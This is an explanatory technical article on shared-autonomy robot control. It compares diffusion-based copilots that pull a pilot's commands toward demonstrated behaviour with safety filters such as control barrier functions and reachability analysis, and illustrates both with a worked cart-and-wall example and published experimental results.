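# Learned Behaviour Priors and Explicit Safety Filters for Constraining Human Commands

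## Two ways to correct a dangerous command

In shared autonomy, a person and a computer jointly control one machine, such as a robot arm, a drone or a wheelchair. The person steers, often with a joystick, and the computer can alter each command before it reaches the motors. Engineers use shared autonomy where neither does well alone. An underwater robot, for example, often cannot interpret its surroundings well enough to act by itself. Direct remote control is also hard, because the operator must interpret a video feed and drive every low-level motion at the same time. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute this difficulty to limited viewpoints, delay and the mismatch between a human body and a robot's. They argue that people are good at deciding what the robot should do but bad at aligning parts to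 the millimetre through an interface with these limits.

Researchers call the person giving commands the pilot and the program that may alter them the copilot. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), four pilots tried to reach a landing pad with and without a copilot. They succeeded more often and crashed less with one. The pair also reached the pad more often than the copilot did alone, but crashed more often. The pilot's commands therefore helped the copilot find the destination but also caused much of the crash risk. Four participants is a very small sample, and Reddy, Dragan and Levine call the evidence mainly anecdotal.

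There are two main ways to build a copilot meant to prevent accidents. It can pull every command toward behaviour learned from recordings of safe operation, or it can check every command against a stated safety condition and change only those that would violate it.

### Why the copilot usually lacks the goal

A copilot could correct a pilot more easily if it were given the pilot's goal, but it usually has only the commands and the scene. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, give the example of a person steering a robot arm around a kitchen. Once the gripper holds a sponge, the person probably wants to wipe a plate, but might want to put the sponge in the microwave. In the standard approach, the program has a fixed list of goals. It estimates from the joystick movements which goal is most likely, then blends the pilot's command with the command that would serve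 that goal. If the real goal isn't on the list, the program cannot infer it. Fu and colleagues instead have a language model propose new goals as the scene changes, and they return full control to the person when the joystick movements match none of them.

Even with a short, complete list of possible goals, a copilot does not know at the start which one the pilot wants. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), 28 people had to land a drone on one of nine platforms under conditions that made depth hard to judge. The copilot was not told which platform the pilot wanted and had to infer it from the pilot's actions and two depth cameras. Success rose from 51.4% without the copilot to 98.2% with it, so a copilot can help without being told the goal, at least when the possible goals are few and visible.

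Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, list cases where the pilot's goal is harder to infer. The set of goals may be very large or unspecified, or the pilot may change goals halfway, like a driver who spots a parking space and decides to take it. They add that inference tends to work only once the pilot is close to the goal, when there is less left to help with.

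Preventing accidents is easier than guessing where the pilot is going, because some requirements apply whatever the destination. In Schaff and Walter's example, a driver should stay in the lane and avoid pedestrians on any trip. A copilot that enforces only such requirements can leave the destination to the pilot.

### States, commands and accidents

In control theory, a machine's *state* is a set of numbers sufficient to predict what it will do next, given the commands it receives. For a drone, these include position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. Position alone is not enough, because a hovering drone and a diving drone can be at the same point. A *command* is the control input the pilot gives at one moment, usually called an *action* in machine learning. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the command. The rule can also include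 an input that nobody controls, to account for wind, worn motors and errors in the model.

A *demonstration* is a recording of competent operation, stored as a sequence of states with the action taken in each. The demonstrator doesn't have to be human. In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) recorded programs that they had already trained to do several of their tasks. The recording shows what the demonstrator did but not why, so it doesn't distinguish an action taken to avoid a crash from one taken out of habit.

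The *failure set* is the collection of states that count as accidents, such as contact with a wall. A state outside the failure set can still be unsafe. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying toward an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The *safe set* excludes such states because it contains only states from which some sequence of allowed actions avoids the failure set for ever.

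Hsu and colleagues call this collection the *maximal* safe set and use "safe set" more broadly, for any region that a controller can keep the machine inside without an accident. Smaller safe sets are easy to find. In a static environment, for example, all the collision-free states in which a robot stands still form one, but a robot confined to that set is useless because it can never move.

### A cart and a wall

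The simplest machine that shows the difference between the two sets is a cart on a straight track. It is *d* metres from a wall and moves toward it at *v* metres per second. The pilot commands an acceleration *a* between −2 and +2 m/s². Positive values speed the cart up toward the wall and negative values brake it. If the pilot holds *a* for *t* seconds, the dynamics give

- new speed = *v* + *at*
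- new distance = *d* − *vt* − *at*²/2

Under full braking (*a* = −2), the speed reaches zero after *v*/2 seconds. Substituting that time into the second line gives a stopping distance of *v*²/2 − *v*²/4 = *v*²/4 metres. No allowed command stops the cart sooner, so a cart moving toward the wall is in the safe set exactly when *d* is at least *v*²/4. A cart that is standing still or backing away is safe at any *d* of zero or more.

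Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works through the same example for any braking limit, where the stopping distance is *v*² divided by twice the limit. Derajić's failure set is *d* < 0, so a cart that halts at exactly *d* = 0 has not failed. This makes sense if the distance already includes a small margin in front of the wall. States outside both the failure set and the safe set are called *inevitable collision states*. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

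Now let *d* = 5 and *v* = 4, and let the pilot command +1. Full braking would stop the cart in 16/4 = 4 metres, with one metre to spare, so the state is safe. The table shows what happens if the pilot holds a single command.

| Command held (m/s²) | Cart leaves the safe set after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.16 s | reaches the wall after 1.10 s at 5.1 m/s |
| 0 | 0.25 s | reaches the wall after 1.25 s at 4.0 m/s |
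| −1 | 0.54 s | reaches the wall after 1.55 s at 2.4 m/s |
| −2 | never | stops after 2 s, 1 m from the wall |

The pilot's +1 command is dangerous to hold, but it does no irreparable harm at the instant the pilot gives it. After a tenth of a second at +1, the cart is 4.60 metres from the wall and needs 4.20 metres to stop. After two tenths, it is 4.18 metres away and needs 4.41. From then on a collision is certain, although the cart won't reach the wall for most of another second. The danger of a command therefore depends partly on how long it runs before someone or something can replace it. If the pilot lets go of the joystick, the cart coasts, which only delays the point of no return to a quarter of a second. From the starting state, the cart needs constant braking of at least 1.6 m/s² to avoid the wall.

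### Two questions about the same command

The two kinds of copilot would put different questions to that +1.

The first kind uses a *learned prior*, a model of which actions demonstrators take in each state. In recent work this is usually a diffusion model, which adds some noise to the command and then removes it in a way that moves the command toward demonstrated behaviour. For the cart, the correction therefore depends on what the demonstrators did in the recordings. If they were already braking hard at 5 metres and 4 m/s, then +1 is unusual and the copilot pulls it toward braking. If they tended to arrive fast and brake late, +1 may count as normal. The calculation doesn't include the wall, which affects the correction only through how the demonstrators responded to it.

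The second kind is a *safety filter*, a program that changes a command only if it threatens a stated safety condition. It checks whether an accident could still be avoided after the command is carried out. Barrier functions and shields are two ways to compute this check. The check requires a failure set, a model of the dynamics and the limits on the commands, but no demonstrations or assumptions about what a sensible pilot would want.

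Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter used with a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system, on these jets since 2014, detected the impending crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not need to infer the student's goal, so it worked even though the unconscious student had none.

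Neither method needs the pilot's goal as an input, but they treat unusual goals differently. Yoneda and colleagues state that their method assumes the pilot's intended behaviour has some probability under the demonstrated behaviour. If a pilot wants to do something that no demonstrator ever did, a learned prior treats the command as a mistake, but a safety filter allows it as long as the system can still be kept safe afterwards.

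The advantage shifts to the learned prior when a pilot is clumsy but not in danger. Yoneda and colleagues also had people steer a real robot arm to place a ring-shaped disk over one of two posts. Drifting a centimetre to the side of the post would not cause an accident, so a filter built only to prevent collisions would ignore the error, but a learned prior can correct it because the demonstrations show how to place a disk.

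Researchers disagree about how much this help reduces safety. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which proposes a filter for AI-assisted motor racing, says that recent shared-autonomy methods that try to preserve the pilot's control without a principled safety analysis often have elevated failure rates. This criticism comes from researchers proposing their own filter, but it does reflect a real difference between the two approaches. Someone designing a filter has to define what counts as an accident, whereas someone training a prior can leave that implicit in the choice of recordings.

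The *residual copilot* shares features with both a learned prior and a safety filter. It is a learned policy whose output is added to the pilot's command as a correction, so a pilot's command of +1 and a correction of −2.5 would give the cart −1.5. In Schaff and Walter's version, training makes the corrections as small as possible on average while keeping a score above a set threshold. The score penalises crashes whatever the pilot's destination, so the designers state what they want to avoid, as they would for a filter. But the trained network has learned from experience, as a prior has, and nothing checks its corrections against a safe set while the machine is running.

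The constraint is also weaker. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, note that limits on expected cost replace the strict guarantee of never leaving a safe set with one about probabilities or averages. A residual copilot can therefore meet its constraint and still crash occasionally, if its other flights keep the average cost low enough.

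## Denoising a command toward demonstrated behaviour

A copilot with a learned prior has to turn the cart pilot's +1 command into something a demonstrator might have done at 5 metres and 4 m/s, while preserving what the pilot was trying to do. Most recent copilots do this with diffusion models that learn to remove noise from demonstrated actions.

### How a diffusion model learns actions

Training starts from a demonstrated action x₀, which for the cart is a single acceleration. A *forward process* blurs the action in K steps, each of which shrinks it a little and adds noise:

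xₖ = √αₖ · xₖ₋₁ + √(1 − αₖ) · ε

Here ε is a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and αₖ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer fixes for each step. A sum of normal noises is itself normal, so one formula gives the result of the first k steps together:

xₖ = √ᾱₖ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε, where ᾱₖ = α₁ · α₂ · … · αₖ

The number ᾱₖ is the share of the action's variance that remains after k steps. It falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so almost nothing of the action is left by step K.

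The model itself is a neural network that guesses the noise. In each round of training, the program picks a recorded state and action, a random step k and a random ε, and computes xₖ. It gives the network xₖ, k and the state, then adjusts the network to shrink the squared error between the guess ε̂ and the true noise:

loss = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₖ, k, state)‖²

Only the action receives noise, so the network always has the exact state and can learn that being 5 metres from a wall calls for different actions than being 50 metres away. Yoneda and colleagues remove the goal from the state before training because the copilot will not have it during use.

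Many different actions could have produced the same xₖ, each with a different ε. The squared error is smallest when the network returns the average of those noises, weighted by how likely each one is. Subtracting the network's output therefore moves xₖ toward actions that demonstrators often took in that state.

To generate an action from nothing, the program starts with pure noise and applies a *reverse step* K times:

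xₖ₋₁ = (xₖ − (1 − αₖ)/√(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε̂) / √αₖ + ηₖ · z

Here z is fresh noise and ηₖ sets how much of it to add, with none in the last step. Small steps let the result settle on one plausible action, such as steering left or right round a tree. Removing all the predicted noise at once would give an average of the plausible actions, which in this case would steer into the tree.

### Adding only part of the noise

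A full run from pure noise would ignore the pilot entirely. Yoneda and colleagues instead run the forward process only part of the way, and call the share of it that they run the *forward diffusion ratio*, γ. The copilot receives the current state and the pilot's command *a*, and works as follows:

1. Multiply γ by K and round to get the number of steps, m. Yoneda and colleagues use K = 50, so γ = 0.4 gives m = 20.
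2. Draw a random ε.
3. Add m steps' worth of noise to the command in one go: xₘ = √ᾱₘ · *a* + √(1 − ᾱₘ) · ε.
4. Take xₘ as the starting point for denoising, in place of pure noise.
5. Apply the reverse step for k = m, m − 1, and so on down to 1, giving the network the current state each time.
6. Send the resulting x₀ to the machine.

The copilot repeats all six lines at each control moment, with a new state, command and noise. The pilot's command enters only at line 3, and the program then treats it as a demonstrated action with noise added. The network therefore needs no recordings of pilots, and a designer can change γ without retraining it.

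At γ = 0 the command passes through unchanged, while at γ = 1 the noise erases it and the copilot acts alone. Raising γ between these extremes reduces *fidelity*, or closeness to the pilot's command, and increases *conformity*, or closeness to demonstrated behaviour. Yoneda and colleagues bound how far the output is likely to stray from the command, using a result from image editing, where a similar procedure turns rough sketches into realistic pictures.

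γ counts steps, which is not the same as counting lost signal. In the 2023 work the noise per step rises along an S-shaped curve, so the early steps do very little. If the curve is a sigmoid over the common range from −6 to 6, γ = 0.2 keeps about 97.5% of the signal variance and γ = 0.4 about 76%.

### The cart with an ideal denoiser

We can work out the correction for the cart by hand. Suppose that at 5 metres and 4 m/s the demonstrators' accelerations follow a normal distribution with mean μ = −1.8 and standard deviation σ = 0.2, and that the denoiser has learned this distribution perfectly. The pilot commands u = +1.

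The noised command is x = √ᾱ · u + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε, which averages √ᾱ · u. The denoiser treats x as a blurred demonstration. If it were one, x would have

- mean √ᾱ · μ
- variance ᾱσ² + (1 − ᾱ)
- covariance √ᾱ · σ² with the original action

For normal variables, the average original action given x is μ plus the covariance divided by the variance, times the distance of x from its mean:

μ + √ᾱσ² / (ᾱσ² + 1 − ᾱ) · (x − √ᾱ · μ)

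Replacing x by its average, √ᾱ · u, gives the average command that the copilot sends:

μ + w · (u − μ), where w = ᾱσ² / (ᾱσ² + 1 − ᾱ)

On average, the output is a weighted mean of the pilot's command and the demonstrators' usual action, with weight w on the pilot's command. If half the signal variance remains, w = 0.02/0.52 = 0.038 and the command becomes −1.8 + 0.038 × 2.8 = −1.69. If 90% remains, w = 0.036/0.136 = 0.265 and the command becomes −1.06.

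| Signal variance kept (ᾱ) | Weight on the pilot (w) | Average command (m/s²) | Outcome if the cart holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.00 | reaches the wall at 5.1 m/s |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | +0.44 | reaches the wall at 4.5 m/s |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | −1.06 | reaches the wall at 2.3 m/s |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | −1.69 | stops 0.27 m from the wall |
| 0 | 0 | −1.80 | stops 0.56 m from the wall |

Keeping 90% of the signal gives the pilot's command only about a quarter of the weight, because even modest noise, with a standard deviation of 0.32 m/s², exceeds the demonstrators' standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². If the demonstrators' standard deviation were 1 m/s², ᾱ = 0.5 would turn a command of +1 m/s² into −0.4 m/s², and the cart would hit the wall if it held that command. These figures depend on measuring commands in m/s², since rescaling them would change the effect of a given ᾱ.

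Individual outputs also vary around these averages. At ᾱ = 0.5 their standard deviation is about 0.2, and roughly a third of them brake less than the 1.6 m/s² that the cart needs from this state. A real copilot would recompute the command many times before the cart reached the wall, so one weak output would do little harm. The pull also changes good commands. A pilot who brakes fully, at −2, gets about −1.81 on average, which is enough here but would not be enough from a state with no distance to spare.

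### Why too much noise leads to the wrong goal

At the wall, all the demonstrators do roughly the same thing. Where they do two different things, noise can carry a command from one to the other. Suppose a robot reaches a fork where half the demonstrators commanded −1 (left) and half +1 (right), with hardly any variation, and the pilot commands −1. After noising, the command is some number x, and an ideal denoiser ends on the right with odds of exp(2√ᾱ · x/(1 − ᾱ)) to 1. Averaged over the noise, the copilot turns a left command into a right one

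- 0.2% of the time at ᾱ = 0.9
- 22% of the time at ᾱ = 0.5
- 45% of the time at ᾱ = 0.1
- half the time once the command is gone

A moderate γ can work because it adds enough noise to hide a wobble of the joystick, but not enough to hide whether the pilot was steering left or right. If the noise hides the direction too, the denoiser can rely only on the demonstrations, which contain both goals. Mistakes can then reinforce themselves. If the pilot wants to go left but the robot drifts into the right-hand branch, most demonstrations from that position continue to the right, so the model steers right even more strongly.

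Yoneda and colleagues saw this in a simple simulation where a pilot steered a point toward the left-hand one of two goals. Without help, the point arrived in two runs out of ten and timed out in the rest. With a moderate γ, it nearly always arrived. As γ approached 1, the paths became smooth and efficient, but half of them went to the right-hand goal.

### The 2023 experiments

Most of Yoneda and colleagues' tests replaced the human with *surrogate pilots*, which they made by impairing a program that was good at the task. The "laggy" pilot often repeated its previous command, and the "noisy" pilot often gave a random one. In Lunar Lander, the pilot had to land a spacecraft on a randomly placed pad whose location only the pilot knew. In Lunar Reacher, the pilot had to reach a random point above the ground. The copilot learned each task from ten million recorded transitions, each consisting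 of a state and the action taken there. Each entry in the table is an average over 300 episodes, and flying out of bounds counts as a crash.

| Task and pilot | Success at γ = 0 / 0.4 / 1 | Crashes at γ = 0 / 0.4 / 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lander, noisy | 21% / 68% / 29% | 28% / 8% / 18% |
| Lander, laggy | 21% / 75% / 26% | 77% / 10% / 16% |
| Lander, expert | 78% / 79% / 29% | 12% / 8% / 15% |
| Reacher, noisy | 14% / 45% / 31% | 77% / 38% / 47% |
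| Reacher, laggy | 31% / 55% / 31% | 69% / 31% / 46% |
| Reacher, expert | 49% / 55% / 29% | 44% / 32% / 50% |

Success rises and then falls as γ increases, as the fork example predicts. Yoneda and colleagues describe crashes in Lunar Lander as generally falling when γ rises, but their reported crash rates are higher at γ = 1 than at 0.4 for all three pilots. A copilot that acts purely on the demonstrations still crashes about one lander in six, even though the researchers had discarded every failed recording. Closer conformity to the demonstrations therefore did not always reduce crashes, and the pilots' commands seem to have carried information that helped avoid crashes as well as find the goal.

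Human participants gained less than the surrogate pilots. Seventeen people flew ten test episodes per task with the copilot and ten without. They had practised with each but were not told which was which. In Lunar Lander, the copilot reduced their crash rate from 98% to 61% and raised their success rate from 2% to 32%. In Lunar Reacher, crashes fell from 83% to 65% and successes rose from 17% to 35%. These improvements are large, but most assisted flights still crashed. The surrogates were probably too easy to help, since they were skilled pilots with intermittent faults, whereas the participants could hardly land.

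The disk-placing test on a real robot arm was much easier. Fourteen people watched through a video feed and succeeded in 89% of attempts without the copilot and in all attempts with it. The copilot also reduced the average attempt from 209 control steps to 144. Participants rated it above direct control on every quality in the questionnaire except responsiveness. Yoneda and colleagues suspect this was because the copilot strongly corrected movements away from both posts, which made people feel that it disregarded their input.

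In a simulated task, an arm had to push a block into one of two zones. With γ = 0.2, the copilot raised the correct-goal rate from 62% to 76% for a noisy pilot and from 42% to 74% for a laggy one, but lowered it from 99% to about 95% for an expert, who needed no help. The expert's remaining episodes all timed out, so at this setting the copilot slowed the expert without sending the block to the wrong zone. At γ = 1, pushing the block into the wrong zone became the main type of failure, and the correct-goal rate was between 51% and 53% for every pilot.

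The best γ was 0.4 for one kind of task and 0.2 for another, and a designer had to find it by trial. Much of the later work tries to make this choice matter less. Diffusion copilots have also become a baseline for other designs. Sha and colleagues, for example, compared their residual copilot with one in 2026.

### One-step denoising and longer plans

Every reverse step needs one run of the network, so γ = 0.4 takes twenty runs per command. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to one with a *consistency model*. It first trains a diffusion model as a teacher, then runs it without the fresh noise z, so that each noisy action follows one fixed path to one clean action. It then trains a student network to give the same output for neighbouring points on the same path. Since the path ends at the clean action, the student learns to produce that action in one step instead of returning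 an average of all the possibilities.

The copilot also adds no noise to the command. It treats the command as an already noisy version of a good action, with an assumed noise level in place of γ. This makes the outcome at the fork deterministic. By symmetry, a deterministic path that starts on the left can never cross the midpoint, so an ideal model would send every left command left. Sun and colleagues argue more generally that their method finds the nearest demonstrated action. Their argument uses a weighted average that gives nearer actions more weight, so the nearest one dominates only when the assumed noise is small compared with the gaps between actions.

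In Lunar Lander, the new method took about 1 to 2 milliseconds per correction, compared with 10 to 19 for the 2023 method. Even the older method can make fifty corrections a second, so with networks this small the success rates matter more than the speed. A noisy surrogate pilot succeeded 26% of the time alone, 56% with the older copilot and 85% with the new one. With a "slow" pilot, whose commands point the right way but are too weak, the older copilot did better, succeeding 93% of the time compared with 80% for the new one.

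The gap widened when the task needed precision, as in plugging in a simulated charger with half a millimetre of clearance. Four surrogate pilots succeeded 17% to 32% of the time alone and never with the older copilot, although Sun and colleagues tried ten noise schedules. With the consistency model, they succeeded 29% to 70% of the time, depending on the pilot. Each simulated task used 200,000 recorded transitions, a fiftieth of the number the 2023 copilot had for Lunar Lander.

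A variant of the model also receives a prediction of where the pilot's command would take the machine next, as a hint about the pilot's intention. In the plots for Lunar Lander and peg insertion, this variant's success rate stayed flat when the assumed noise rose past its best level, so the noise level needs less careful tuning. Ten people then used the variant to insert pegs with a real arm, seeing only a side-on camera view, and their success rate rose from 67% to 83%. Sun and colleagues did not compare it with the 2023 copilot, because they could not find settings that made the copilot work on that task.

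A copilot that corrects one command at a time can also switch between conflicting corrections from one moment to the next. *DiSCo* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has the diffusion model plan a sequence of actions that fits what the pilot has done recently. It starts the denoising from the pilot's own actions and uses *inpainting*, an image-editing technique in which the model fills in missing parts around fixed ones. The project page, *disco shared autonomy*, also lists a receding horizon, which means the copilot carries out only the start of each plan before making a new one. At the fork, a few past commands to the left would count as evidence against a plan that goes right. Wang and colleagues report better performance in simulated driving and robot-arm tasks. The method has other settings besides γ, because the designer must also balance conformity and the pilot's intent against how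 responsive the machine feels.

### Intervening only when it helps

All these copilots alter every command, including an expert's. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (Interventional Diffusion Assistance), keep the diffusion copilot but add a test for whether to use its output. The test uses a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward if the machine takes a given action now and an expert takes over afterwards. For every possible goal, the program compares the value of the copilot's action with that of the pilot's. If the copilot's action has the higher value for every goal, the machine carries it out; otherwise it carries out the pilot's command unchanged.

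At the fork, the copilot cannot overrule the pilot's command to go left, because left is better than right if the goal is on the left, but it can overrule a command that would flip the spacecraft, which is bad wherever the landing pad is. McMahan and colleagues prove that the pilot and copilot together do at least as well as the pilot alone when the pilot is nearly perfect, and at least as well as the copilot when the pilot is about as bad as possible.

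The clearest evidence comes from a simulated two-jointed arm that had to touch targets anywhere within reach. An expert program hit 18.8 targets a minute alone and none with the always-on copilot, even at γ = 0.2. With so many possible targets, the copilot apparently could not infer the pilot's target from the commands. With the intervention test, the expert returned to 18.8, and a noisy pilot improved from 1.6 to 3.3.

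Eight people also flew Lunar Lander without knowing which mode was active.

| Mode | Success | Crash | Timeout | Landing off the pad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Copilot always on | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Copilot only when better for every goal | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Selective intervention gave the pilots many more successful landings, but also more than twice as many crashes as constant correction. The value function combines progress toward the goal with safety, so a better chance of landing can outweigh some risk. The always-on copilot may also have been at a disadvantage. McMahan and colleagues ran it at γ = 0.2, which they describe as the best setting from the 2023 work, but Yoneda and colleagues had used 0.4 for Lunar Lander.

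Like a safety filter, this copilot lets commands through by default, but it decides when to intervene using expected reward instead of a safe set. Unlike partial diffusion alone, it therefore requires someone to define a reward and, in this version, to train an expert in simulation to estimate the values. *Diffusion-SAFE* (Fan and Kennedy, 2025) also applies partial diffusion only after a second model detects risk in a driver's behaviour.

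### Steering large pretrained policies

By 2026, researchers no longer had to train a prior for each task. A *vision-language-action model*, trained on recordings of many different tasks, produces robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. Several of these models use *flow matching*, a method closely related to diffusion. In flow matching, a network learns a velocity that carries noise to an action along a fixed path. The pilot can state the goal in words, which leaves less guesswork about what the pilot wants. But partial diffusion is poorly suited to these models.

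Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, found a mechanical reason. Their model, π0.5, generates 32 numbers for each moment of movement, but the robot uses only eight. A joystick command can supply those eight but not the other 24. Filling the gap with random noise breaks the relations the model has learned among all 32, and the arm jerks. Song and colleagues instead start the model from noise in all 32 numbers and push the result toward the pilot's command at every denoising step. They treat the command as an imprecise measurement of the action the pilot wants. How imprecise they assume it to be determines whether the pilot or the model has more influence, much as the weight w does for the cart. On a task with a drawer, this method cut the typical acceleration from 12.3 to 3.0 rad/s² and the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by a factor of almost seven.

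In the main study, 17 beginners rearranged objects on a table by voice and joystick. The robot moved by itself until it was about to grasp or release something, then prompted the person to steer. Participants completed 91% of the subtasks this way, compared with 14% when the model followed spoken instructions alone and 96% with the joystick alone. The assistance did not improve on the joystick's completion rate, but people had to give input only 57% of the time and found the work easier. They trusted the system less than direct control.

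Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, run the flow backwards instead of starting from random noise. They take a crude action such as "move left", compute which noise would have produced it, and run the model forwards from that noise. This would return the crude action exactly if the steps were infinitely fine, but with ten coarse steps, small errors add up and correct the action by shifting it toward what the model normally does.

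Tang and colleagues tested this on 42 simulated tasks that the model almost never solved alone, with another AI model choosing the directions in place of a person. Flow reversal raised the success rate by at least ten percentage points on 11 of the tasks, while partial noising did so on only four. They found partial noising very sensitive to the amount of noise, so the difficulty of choosing γ seen in 2023 remains in much larger models.

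Another approach leaves the denoising unchanged and combines only the final actions. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three simple rules for this on a real robot arm with 13 people. Direct control succeeded in 34.5% of attempts and the pretrained model alone in 8.3%. Averaging the two actions whenever the person touched the controls raised success to 64.3%, and weighting them by how well their directions agreed raised it to 67.2%. The best result, 77.4%, came from giving the person full control on touch and returning it to the model afterwards. Under that rule, the model does part of the task but does not correct the person's commands, so a dangerous command reaches the robot unchanged.

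## Filtering a command through a computed safe set

A safety filter needs a safe set to check commands against. Most methods compute this set before the machine moves, but they represent it differently. A control barrier function is a formula, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability produces a table of safety margins, and a shield stores the safe states of a simplified model. A predictive filter computes little in advance and searches for an escape plan at every step.

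### Control barrier functions

For the cart, the formula follows from the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/4

h is the distance left after full braking, so it is zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. If the cart is backing away, its speed doesn't matter, so h = d. At 5 metres and 4 m/s, h = 1.

A filter could ignore h until it reached zero. A barrier filter acts earlier, by limiting how fast h may fall:

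rate of change of h ≥ −κ · h

The designer chooses the *barrier rate* κ, a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks with h and reaches zero at h = 0. The function h is a *control barrier function* (CBF) if, in every state of the safe set, at least one allowed command satisfies this inequality.

A filter that always satisfies it keeps the machine in the safe set for ever, a property known as *forward invariance*. The proof is short. The product e^(κt) · h(t) changes at the rate e^(κt) · (h′ + κh), where h′ is the rate of change of h. The inequality keeps h′ + κh at zero or above, so the product never falls below its starting value, h(0). Therefore

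h(t) ≥ h(0) · e^(−κt)

and an h that starts at zero or above never becomes negative. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, state a more general theorem, in which any function that is zero at h = 0 and increases with h can replace κh. They require that the command changes without jumps as the state changes, and that h has a non-zero slope at the edge of the set.

In the 1940s, Nagumo showed that a system without a pilot stays in a set exactly when h does not fall at the set's edge. Some later methods for controlled systems were stricter than necessary because they required that h not fall anywhere. Under that rule, the moving cart would have to brake fully at every distance from the wall.

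With κ in the condition, the cart's allowed commands follow in four steps:

- The distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate *a*.
- So h changes at the rate −v − (v/2) · *a*.
- The condition is therefore −v − (v/2) · *a* ≥ −κh.
- Rearranging gives *a* ≤ 2κh/v − 2.

With κ = 1, the limit at 5 metres and 4 m/s is 2/4 − 2 = −1.5. The pilot's command of +1 exceeds this limit, so the filter sends −1.5, the nearest allowed command. If the pilot had been braking at 1.8, the filter would have left the command unchanged. At h = 0 the limit is −2 at any speed and for any κ, so the filter allows only full braking, which the cart can always apply.

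Most machines take several inputs at once, and the filter then finds the nearest allowed command by solving a small *quadratic program*:

minimise ‖u − u_pilot‖², subject to p · u ≥ q

Here u is the command as a list of numbers. The state fixes p and q, because for most robots the rate of change of h depends linearly on the command. With one barrier and no limits on the inputs, the solution is a formula. If the pilot's command breaks the condition, the filter sends

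u = u_pilot + (q − p · u_pilot)/‖p‖² · p

This changes the command only along the direction p. If a pilot steers a simple velocity-controlled robot diagonally into a wall, the filter removes the motion toward the wall and keeps the motion along it. With several barriers or motor limits, a standard solver finds the filtered command, usually fast enough to run at every control step.

The choice of κ determines how early the filter intervenes. The table gives its effect on the cart at 4 m/s.

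| Barrier rate κ (per second) | Highest acceleration allowed at 5 m | Distance below which the filter changes a +1 command |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.75 m/s² | 16 m |
| 1 | −1.5 m/s² | 10 m |
| 3 | −0.5 m/s² | 6 m |
| 6 | +1 m/s² | 5 m |

All four values keep the cart safe, but they would feel very different to the pilot. If the pilot keeps commanding +1 with κ = 1, braking rises from 1.5 to about 1.7 m/s² and then eases off. After two seconds the cart is 26 centimetres from the wall and moving at 0.7 m/s. It continues to slow as it approaches the wall and never reaches it.

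In practice, a filter runs on a computer that holds each command for a short time, so it compares h now with h at the next step. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the condition allows each step to use up at most a share s of the margin. At s = 1, the next state only has to be safe, while values near 0 make the filter intervene early. For a cart with a control step of 0.1 seconds, s = 0.1 gives a limit of −1.49, almost the same as the limit for κ = 1.

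### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The formula for the cart was easy to find because full braking is obviously the safest response. For a drone among several obstacles, the safest response may be to climb, turn or brake, depending on its speed and tilt. Nobody can write down h by inspection in this case, but *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* can compute it.

The designer supplies a margin g(x) for each state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative inside the failure set. The *safety value function* V(x) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. It satisfies the *safety Bellman equation*:

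V(x) = the smaller of g(x) and the highest V(next state) that any allowed command can reach

The worst margin is either the present one or one that comes later. A computer can therefore start with V = g and apply the equation repeatedly, looking one step further ahead each time. With one-second steps and the distance d as the margin, the cart at 5 metres and 4 m/s gives the following values:

1. With no look ahead, V = 5.
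2. One second of full braking takes the cart to 2 metres at 2 m/s, so V = 2.
3. Another second takes it to 1 metre at a standstill, so V = 1.
4. A standing cart can stay where it is, so V remains 1.

The result equals d − v²/4, so the barrier in the previous section is the cart's safety value function. In general, the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set, because V is negative only if every sequence of commands leads to an accident.

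The calculation can also assume that a disturbance is always as harmful as its known limits allow. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the disturbance as responding to the machine's commands, like an opponent in a game. If wind could push the cart toward the wall at up to 0.5 m/s², only 1.5 m/s² of braking would be certain. The stopping distance at 4 m/s would rise from 4 to 5.33 metres, so the cart 5 metres from the wall would no longer be in the safe set.

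#### The last-resort filter

The simplest filter passes every command while V is positive and applies the safest command when V reaches zero. Researchers call this the *least restrictive* filter, and it gives the pilot the most freedom. If the cart's pilot holds +1, the filter does nothing for 0.16 seconds, then brakes fully until the cart stops at *d* = 0.

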